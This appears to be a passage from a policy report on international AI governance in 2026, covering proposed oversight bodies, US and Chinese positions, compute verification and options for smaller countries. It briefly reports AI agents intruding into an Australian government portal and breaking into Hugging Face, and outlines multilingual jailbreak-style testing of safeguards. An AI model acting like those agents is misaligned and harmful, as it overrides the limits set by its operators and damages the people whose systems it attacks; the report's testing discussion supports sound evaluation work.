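A channel between the United States and China would let the two governments ask each other about an incident. Other leaders want a permanent institution with a larger role. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared his proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, would rather copy the Financial Stability Board, which has no inspectors and cannot give orders. Both leaders signed the same declaration in September 2026, but the bodies they want would do very different work.

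### Four jobs for an international body

An international body could set common standards, such as how to test whether a model can take over a power company's network, and verify that companies and governments follow them. It could also bring governments together in an emergency, and permit or forbid models, as the FAA does with aircraft designs.

| Job | What it needs | Who does it now | Who objects |
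|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Technical staff, a modest budget, developers willing to try out the tests | The network of safety institutes; the EU through its code of practice; China's TC260 | The US government, if standards turn into global rules |
| Verify compliance | Access to models, records and data centres; the host government's consent | The EU's AI Office, for models on its market; nobody between states | The US government; companies guarding trade secrets |
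| Convene states in an emergency | An agreed trigger and officials on call | The UN Security Council, if its members want to meet | Few openly, though the US warns against a drift toward global governance |
| Forbid or permit a model | A treaty, and states prepared to punish violations | National governments and the EU | The US government; many supporters of open models |

A government can agree to some of these jobs and refuse others. It might send a diplomat to an emergency meeting, because it gives up very little by doing so, but refuse to let an inspector into a data centre, because the inspector might see military work.

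The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few things that AI must never do. It proposed a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee both, according to Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something*. The campaign left governments to decide what to prohibit, and they had not agreed on a list by early December.

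Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Xinhua reported. Governments could probably agree to such a ban quickly, because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing these weapons by any method since 1975. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. A new ban would add more if it included a requirement that others could check, such as having developers test a model's knowledge of pathogens before publishing its weights.

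### Which jobs to move upward

The usual reason for international action is that harm crosses borders. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). This is a strong argument for a common duty to report incidents. Australia waited weeks to hear of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government portal, and it could not easily have regulated a company in San Francisco. Cross-border harm is a weaker argument for letting an international body approve models, because prompt warnings and quick repairs would prevent some of that harm without an approval process.

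Governments also race each other. Suppose the United States and China would both like their developers to wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, but each fears falling behind if it waits alone. An agreement would solve this problem if each could verify that the other was waiting. Having 190 other governments sign would add little, because those governments are not in the race. The problem therefore calls for a verified agreement between two or three states and does not require a world institution.

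Duplicated testing wastes scarce staff time. Britain's AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy network. If ten institutes each built their own, they would spend 50 months of team time on similar work. Shared tests would free smaller institutes to check safeguards in their own languages. But if every government used the same test, they would all repeat its errors, such as the setup error in Zero Energy. Two independent tests of each dangerous ability would probably be enough.

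The best reason for national governments to make the final decision on a model's release is that voters can hold them accountable. If an international body ordered the withdrawal of a model that Kenyan hospitals used to schedule operations, patients whose operations were cancelled could not vote against the body's officials. A Kenyan minister who made the decision on the same evidence would at least have to defend it to voters.

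Secrecy matters most for tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, since a method that 40 governments hold will probably leak. Governments could keep their methods secret and share only the results. An international body is also poorly suited to stopping an agent that is already attacking, because that requires speed. National governments have the same problem, since only OpenAI could turn its agents off in July.

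Countries' differing values limit what a common standard can cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasts "market-driven" American, "rights-driven" European and "state-driven" Chinese approaches to governing the internet. Chinese regulators test whether a chatbot gives acceptable political answers, and no standard on that subject would suit both Germany and China. Yet both governments would want to know whether a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. International standards should start with a few dangers like this and leave speech, privacy and employment to national or regional law.

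### The leaders' call

Finland and Norway launched their declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. In it, the leaders say they want companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to "trusted evaluation". They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which should be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

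Twenty-two people signed it at the launch, on behalf of 20 countries and the European Commission. Some news agencies reported 22 countries, perhaps because both the president and prime minister of Finland signed. Besides Finland, the countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. According to Hindustan Times, the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the first list.

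The leaders put the list together quickly. Støre said that Carney replied to his message within ten minutes to say Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The wording reflects this haste, since the leaders demand "mandatory" testing from companies when only a government can make a test mandatory. "Enable verification" might mean publishing a method or sending inspectors, and a promise to "explore" commits nobody to either. The vague wording helped bring in governments as different as those of Denmark and the United Arab Emirates, but they will have to agree on what the terms mean if negotiations begin.

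Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing law against developers now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right that the signatories need not wait, and von der Leyen's Commission already has powers it has hardly used. But European law has little power over models outside the European market, so enforcement would not replace an agreement.

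### Canada's board and the Paris meeting

Carney suggested a "technology stability" body in September. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed it with G7 colleagues on 22 September and said the body would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That would go well beyond the role of its namesake, the Financial Stability Board, which does not examine individual banks. A board that tested models would need laboratories, security clearances and early access to models from companies that are mostly American.

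Carney later described a more modest minimum, saying in Shenzhen on 18 November that governments should develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. He also said he had discussed a framework with President Xi (NDTV, *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*). The board still does not exist. On 3 December, Solomon called it urgent but would not confirm that governments will set it up (Global News, 2026).

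On 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety and security with about 50 participants, in Paris and by video. It continued talks that leaders and companies had begun at the G7 summit in June. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone took part, as did the US Treasury secretary. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants describe progress on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as urgent.

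The Paris Call is more practical than September's declaration. ABC Color reports these promises:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the work of the institutes' network, and put results that are not sensitive in one public collection.
- Developers will admit qualified independent experts, disclose known risks and build ways to interrupt their models.
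- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm in other countries.

The last promise could matter a lot to victims, because nobody knows which country's courts would hear a case like Australia's. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the seven companies involved included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Britain plans to put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 would be a natural place to set up Carney's version, because it created the Financial Stability Board and its members include the United States and China.

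### Washington and Beijing at the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's opening debate in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it spreads dangerous knowledge about hacking, biology and chemistry.

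White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He had made a similar argument in February, saying that "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" would spoil the benefits of AI (Telegraph India, *We reject global AI governance*). In June the State Department offered an alternative called "innovation sovereignty", under which free-market countries cooperate on technology instead of restricting it (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

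Kratsios's best argument is about accountability. He said Americans' representatives would regulate for Americans and urged other governments to do the same for their own people. But Congress has passed no law on frontier models, and Australians cannot vote for Congress, even though an American AI agent entered one of their government's portals. The US refusal is also narrower than it sounds, since the government objects mainly to an institution that could bind it. It has its own testing centre in the institutes' network, agreed to an incident channel with China and sent its Treasury secretary to Paris.

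China takes nearly the opposite position in public. It called for shared global governance at the Council meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), and is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Supporting the UN in general terms places few demands on China until someone proposes inspecting Chinese data centres, and it makes the United States look isolated.

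China has meanwhile created its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as independent and says it will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia are among the founders, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

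Those aims are too broad to show whether WAICO will set technical standards or mostly help poorer countries adopt AI, perhaps with Chinese technology. The most concrete offer at the launch was Xi's promise of 5,000 training places over five years. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and signed the Finnish and Norwegian declaration, so the two efforts do not yet divide governments into rival blocs.

The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. In 2004, with the support of all its permanent members, it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI models that help people make such weapons is conceivable, because neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have them.

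### Learning from banks, nuclear inspectors and aviation

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to agree on standards and publish reviews of one another's progress. In June 2026, the board asked for comments on a proposal that banks require human approval before an AI agent makes a large payment, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The board's guidelines are not binding, so each country's regulator decides whether to apply them.

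Such a forum could start within months and include both the United States and China, which are members of the existing one. It would be weaker for AI because peer pressure in banking works on officials who already have legal power over banks. An American delegate could agree that independent experts should test every frontier model, but the US government has no power to require this. Bailey, who now chairs the Financial Stability Board, has warned that many countries have no procedures for managing the release of advanced models, according to *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). Peer pressure is slow even in finance. At the end of 2025, American regulators had still not adopted the last of the bank-capital standards they had helped negotiate in Basel by 2017.

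The IAEA has much stronger powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors count it, seal it and install cameras. If a state cheats, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. In return for accepting these checks, the treaty promises states help with peaceful nuclear technology. AI negotiators could offer a similar bargain, for example access to advanced models and computing power for countries that accept common safety rules. The September declaration contains a hint of this where it expresses concern about unequal access to the benefits of AI.

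The IAEA's inspections would be much harder to reproduce for AI. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy the model and leave the original in place, so a later count would find nothing missing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, the two countries that most need inspecting for AI, admit nuclear inspectors voluntarily and only to some civilian sites.

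In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards, while national regulators such as the FAA certify aircraft. ICAO's auditors check whether each regulator has adequate laws, staff and inspections, and other countries can act on the results. After an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea refused to let Thai airlines start new routes.

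This division suits AI best. A minister would still decide whether to stop a model, and auditors would check whether the country's testers had enough access, skill and independence, which they could do without seeing a model's weights. In Britain, for example, auditors would probably find good testers with no legal right to test, while in China they would find legal powers but few published tests for dangerous abilities. Members could refuse to buy services or rent computing power from companies in a country that failed its audit, though refusing market access would not stop people from downloading open models.

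### Verifying what another state is doing

An agreement to limit or test the largest training runs would depend on governments being able to check what the others were running in their data centres. In 2025 Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and three co-authors set out six largely independent ways to do this. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology.

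The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a declared training run in 2023. In outline, it works like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so that nobody can alter it later unnoticed.
2. The developer then declares what data and code it used.
3. Inspectors pick some intervals between saved copies at random and rerun the training for those intervals on a computer that both sides trust.
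4. If the results do not match the next saved copy, the declaration is false.

Inspectors need to rerun only a little of the training. If the developer lied about 5% of the intervals and inspectors reran 60 of them, the chance of catching at least one lie would be about 95%:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Chips doing the same calculation can produce slightly different results, and the trusted computer would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets. The method also covers only computers that a state has declared.

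A hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. This assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and so performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. With cooling, the chips would use roughly 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the building, but it would look like any other data centre. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, enough for about 45 such runs at once.

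Because so few companies make advanced chips, governments could reduce that uncertainty by recording the chips as they leave the factory. They could do little about chips that buyers already have. Human sources would then be especially important, because a secret run needs engineers, managers and electricians, any of whom might reveal it. The confidential channels that governments promised whistleblowers in Paris could therefore help with verification, as long as the whistleblowers' reports eventually reached foreign governments.

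Some agreements will be easier to verify than others. States could probably check a limit on very large training runs within a few years if they funded the necessary research. They would struggle to check a ban on training a small model to hack, because that training might need only a few dozen chips in an ordinary office.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024, was the first treaty on AI written to bind states. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, Norway, Israel and the United States, then under President Biden. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025. China took no part in the negotiations. Signatories must also ratify the treaty to become parties to it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By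 the end of 2025, it did not have enough ratifications.

States that ratify the treaty must make sure that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law are identified and reduced throughout an AI system's life. They must give people harmed by AI a way to complain, and consider whether to ban uses that violate human rights. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can apply the treaty's rules directly or deal with the risks in another way.

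The treaty has exceptions for defence and national security, and it also excludes research on unreleased systems unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. It is debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face would have met that condition, because the agents attacked a company and took little personal information.

The parties will report on their progress to a conference of all parties, the first time within two years of joining. The treaty provides for no inspectors or fines, and the European Court of Human Rights, another Council of Europe institution, cannot hear cases under it. It is therefore closer to the Financial Stability Board than to the IAEA, even though it is legally binding. Still, the United States, the EU and Japan were able to agree on a text as recently as 2024. They did so in large part because of the exemptions, and a treaty on frontier models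 would have to cover work that this one exempts, including military AI and unreleased systems.

### Whether to start without the two leading powers

Reporter.gr reports that many analysts think a standards body would have little effect without the United States and China, and that the governments pressing hardest for one are mostly customers for AI. A body without both countries could not slow their AI race or inspect their data centres. It might do harm if voters and ministers thought somebody was dealing with the problem, or if its members restrained only their own small developers.

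The treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 is a useful precedent for both sides. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet more than 160 countries did, most of them destroyed their stocks, and legal trade in the weapons almost stopped. But some members left when they no longer felt safe from a country outside the treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the September declaration on AI, decided that they needed mines and left the treaty around the end of 2025.

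A coalition on AI would have an advantage the landmine treaty lacked, because the leading AI companies want to sell to its members. OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe, Canada and Japan, took part in the Paris meeting and already let a British institute test unreleased models. A joint body could probably get similar access by agreement, unless the US government forbade it. If the body found that a new model could take over hospital networks, its members could warn their hospitals and make testing a condition of public contracts. None of this would require American or Chinese membership, though without China the body would learn much less about Chinese models before their release.

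On balance, the coalition is worth building because common tests, incident reports and audits of national regulators would help its members even if no other country joined. Solomon and his colleagues should not present it as a way to control the race between the United States and China, and they should make it easy to join later. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wants practical ways to involve more countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. One way would be to let American and Chinese testers take part in joint exercises before their governments commit to anything, as American testers already do in the institutes' network.

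## What countries without leading AI developers can do

Singapore has a safety institute that can join such exercises, but most countries have no experts to send. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions. The panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

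Countries without leading AI developers still have options. Several of them are inexpensive and useful no matter who built the model, though none would let a government inspect the inner workings of a foreign model.

### Losing access in June 2026

Anthropic's Mythos models, which are very good at finding software flaws, showed how countries can depend on a foreign developer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the first of these models to about 50 organisations, most of them American. Foreign banks, regulators and governments then asked for access, or at least a briefing on the flaws it had found, according to Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*. Anthropic turned down EU regulators, while three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models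 for cyber defense*. In early June Anthropic extended access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. The 150 organisations included the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

On 12 June the US commerce secretary put export controls on the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic cut off all its customers in response (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). ENISA lost its access, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to a preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Two weeks later the US government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*,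 2026).

The cut-off lasted 18 days, and foreign customers could only lobby for it to end sooner. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, thinks the cut-off will hurt the administration's own plan to export American AI, because other countries already wanted more independence.

Most countries couldn't afford to build a rival to Mythos, but they could pay for a backup to the foreign models they use. For example, a hospital whose appointment system runs on a foreign model can keep an open-weight model on a local server and practise switching to it twice a year, even if the backup is several months behind the best models.

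### Conditions on sale and government purchase

A small country can act against a specific harm, even though it lacks the EU's power to make a developer change its product by threatening to close a huge market. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within days xAI announced that it would restrict such edits. Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so, with conditions, at the start of February. British and Californian officials had also opened investigations, so xAI's change can't be credited to the two blocks alone. But Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, and blocking the service took a few days and very little money.

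This worked because anyone could see the harm and check whether it had stopped. Blocking a model for being too good at hacking would mostly hurt the country that blocked it, since attackers abroad could still use the model and the country's own defenders could not.

Governments have more control over what they buy. In February 2025 Australia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices on the advice of its security agencies. A purchase contract can do more than a ban. It can require the supplier to report incidents within two days to a named official, rather than to a general email address as happened with Australia. It can also require test results in the languages the agency uses and several months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model. The main cost is staff who can write and enforce such terms. Very small countries could copy a neighbour's contract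 or buy together, since a supplier that may ignore a customer with 2,000 users will probably negotiate with one that has 200,000.

### Testing for local languages and uses

Foreign developers are least likely to test what importing countries know best, such as how well a system works in local languages. Leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English but more than 60% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, according to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). Models also tend to split text in less common languages into more tokens. Because companies usually charge by the token, speakers of those languages pay more for slower and worse answers (Tech Policy Press' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*).

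Users can also get past safeguards more easily in some of these languages, according to the UN panel's November 2026 brief on AI capacity, as summarised in UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Safeguards can also fail when they don't account for local habits. The panel's July report gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might involve mobile money, and a filter built around American bank fraud could easily miss it.

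Testing for this is cheap because it needs native speakers and an ordinary paid account. Suppose testers write 500 harmful requests in English and translate them into Swahili, and the model wrongly complies with 10% of the English ones and 20% of the Swahili ones. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone) is

√(0.1 × 0.9/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/500) ≈ 0.022

The ten-point gap is about 4.5 times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 requests in each language, the gap would be 1.4 times the standard error, and the developer could reasonably dismiss it. Ten people could run the larger test in a few weeks.

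Singapore has done more AI testing than most countries. In late 2024 its officials had people from nine Asian countries try to draw biased answers from four models, in English and in regional languages, and they succeeded in both. In 2025 it paired 17 organisations using generative AI with specialist testing companies. One product summarised medical reports for a public hospital. The testers found that ready-made test data seldom suited the product, so the hospital's specialists had to help define a good answer. A country with a smaller budget could start by testing its two or three riskiest public uses of AI.

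### Pooling evaluators

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities takes more skill, and few small countries can hire enough people to do it alone. Suppose each of the 11 members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, paid for five evaluators. Together they would have 55, compared with about 30 researchers at Britain's AI Safety Institute in May 2024. If each evaluator cost $200,000 a year, including computing, each country would pay $1 million a year.

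ASEAN has so far done more to issue guidance than to test AI models. It published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. In October 2025 its leaders agreed to set up an AI safety network, but there is no public sign that the network has tested a frontier model. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that leaves regulation to its 55 members. In April 2025 most African governments backed a declaration in Kigali proposing a fund that would aim to raise $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources.

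Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours coalitions of this kind and describes a modest plan that Costa Rica proposed in Geneva. By 2027, countries would agree on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in many languages. None of this requires an AI laboratory. If Chile and Ghana recorded incidents in the same format, each could check whether a fault in a bank's chatbot had already been recorded in the other.

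A regional pool also has to decide whose methods to use. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used a UN event to invite organisations worldwide to share evaluation skills and test sets (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A poor country might sensibly accept help from China in testing American models and from Britain in testing Chinese ones.

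### Risk registers and preparation

A national risk register lists the emergencies a government thinks it may face, with an estimate of how likely and how bad each would be. The British government rates likelihood in five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and impact on five levels, from minor to catastrophic. It estimates the likelihood of deliberate attacks over two years and of accidents over five. Each risk has a lead department that must plan for it.

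Britain rates cyberattacks on hospitals, the electricity grid and banks this way, but treats AI itself as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure on society rather than a single event. A 2025 analysis discussed AI as one of 26 such risks without giving it a score. Leaving out the score makes sense, because "AI" isn't an event and nobody could say what a 5% chance of it meant. But a chronic risk can easily end up with no deadline or budget.

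Most countries would do better to keep the existing entries and ask how AI changes each one. If officials had put the likelihood of a crippling attack on the grid at 1–5%, they could ask whether a result like the one on Zero Energy, Britain's hardest simulated network, raises it to 5–25%. They would then know which preparations to bring forward. A handful of analysts could do this in a few months.

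The preparations cost much more. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, hospitals kept their most urgent services going with backup generators, which would work just as well after a cyberattack. Many poorer countries cannot afford such equipment everywhere, so they would have to start with the hospitals and water plants that serve the most people.

### Criminal and liability law

Most countries can use existing laws to punish someone who commits fraud with AI. Creating new crimes is useful where the existing ones leave a gap. Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, sets a prison term of one to five years for spreading harmful deepfakes of people without their consent. Such a law can be enforced against local offenders but does little against a developer or an anonymous criminal abroad.

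Liability law can help more people harmed by foreign AI products if it gives them somebody local to sue. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. If a defective product injures someone and its maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer or the maker's representative. Those companies have a reason to question the developer closely before they sell its product. The rules protect individuals, so a hospital that lost its records would still have to rely on its contract.

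India and Brazil have taken different routes, but both have so far relied mostly on older laws. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a general AI law for the time being. In February 2026, the government changed its rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated content and the removal of unlawful material within three hours of an order. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, with fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million), but the lower house had not voted on it a year later. Brazil's data protection authority had already ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It let the company resume about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users clearly about the training and give them an easier way to object.

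Officials waiting for a new AI law should first check what their consumer, data protection and banking regulators can already do.

### Joining international bodies

Joining an international AI group requires little beyond the time of a few diplomats, though a small country may badly need them elsewhere. The benefits vary by group. The testing institutes' network offers methods and contacts, while China's new organisation, WAICO, offers training. Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues.

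None of these guarantees access to a model. The EU joined Pax Silica around the time of that summit, on 25–26 June, when the American order still kept ENISA from using Mythos. Leaders at the G7 summit earlier that month discussed giving "trusted partners" access, but Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models* describes only talks. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. This looks sensible for a country that cannot predict which supplier will cut it off.

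### The first month with a dangerous foreign model

*Illustration 6: a warning from abroad.* A country of 15 million people has no frontier AI developer, no AI safety institute, and a national computer emergency response team of 40. An American company starts selling access to a model that can take over a well-defended company network. The government can learn a fair amount about the model by asking.

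| Whom to ask | What it can probably learn | What it probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Published test results, what the safeguards block, whether local organisations can get early access | Full internal results |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | How often the model succeeded, at what cost, and the test's weaknesses | How the attacks worked |
| The US government | Whether it expects to restrict exports | The classified benchmark |
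| Software suppliers and other countries' emergency teams | Which flaws have fixes and which ones attackers are using | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Its own hospitals, banks and grid operators | Which systems are exposed and which have backups | Systems that nobody has recorded |

The last row matters most, and it is the only one that doesn't depend on a foreigner's goodwill. In the first month the government could do the following:

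1. In the first three days, put one official in charge, send these questions and warn the organisations that run essential services.
2. By the end of the first week, list the systems that attackers can reach from the internet and start with flaws that already have fixes.
3. In the second week, have several hospitals restore their records from backups and run a ward on paper for a day.
4. In the third week, scan the government's own software with the new model, or with an open-weight one if the developer refuses access.
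5. In the fourth week, test the safeguards in local languages, send the developer the results and decide whether public bodies may use the model.

Suppose the list contains 3,000 exposed systems. In British measurements, open-weight models took four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones, so the government should plan for criminals to have similar ability in four months, or about 120 days. To finish by then, it must repair 25 systems a day. At ten a day it would need 300 days, finishing nearly three months after even the seven-month mark. The minister can cite that figure when asking the cabinet for more engineers.

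The government cannot make the developer withdraw the model or explain how it works. It also may not hear about the next model if the developer uses it only internally.

### Whether strict rules widen the gap

Many people in poorer countries suspect that risk rules written by rich ones will leave them with less access to AI. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN itself acknowledged that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences had had the least say in designing the rules, IT-Online reported. Rules also have fixed costs. If a country copies a European requirement and an assessment there costs $2 million, a developer that expects to earn $1 million a year from customers there will stay away, and the country's teachers will lose a useful tool. Limits on open weights would remove the only capable models that many countries can run for themselves. In June, an American order issued on security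 grounds stopped foreign organisations from scanning their own systems.

Harm from an unassessed AI system often falls on the people least able to bear it. The panel considers poorer countries disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have less capacity to withstand and repair the damage. In 2022, before AI could carry out such attacks unaided, Costa Rica had to declare a national emergency after criminals attacked its government's computers. Unlike a bank in Zurich, which can hire specialists to fix the problems a bad model causes, a rural clinic may give patients the wrong advice and never find out.

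This reply shows that someone should do the assessment, but not that the importing country should pay for it or repeat it. Keeping a product out of Nigeria does nothing for a Yoruba speaker, who could benefit a lot if developers had to publish how often it makes errors in Yoruba. Poorer countries could accept another regulator's tests for dangerous abilities and add a short local test. Chatham House similarly argues for common evaluation methods, which would let a developer show compliance in several countries without paying for a separate certificate in each.

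Whether to restrict open weights is a harder question. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a restriction would protect Nigerians as much as Americans. If its main danger is hacking, whether a restriction helps Nigerians depends on whether their defenders would get the model some other way. Rich countries that want such restrictions should therefore commit in writing to supervised access in return, since the events of June showed how quickly an informal arrangement can end.

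### What Geneva said and funded

The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary of the July meeting on 8 September, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They saw agreement on four points, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
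- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would object to these, which limits what they can settle. Statements from individual delegations differed more. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, or in those of Japan and Turkey. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. The article, co-written by a participant in a side panel, argues that universal access to the technology is the subject most likely to produce real commitments.

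The UN process has so far produced little money. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, according to the United Nations. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked in Geneva for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). In mid-September dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* still described the fund as something Guterres had called for, and there is no public sign that any government pledged money to it at the Dialogue.

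Even the full $3 billion, split equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, would give each a single payment of only about $22 million, roughly a quarter of what Britain's institute spends in a year. That could pay for local-language test sets and a small team for several years, but not for a national computing centre.

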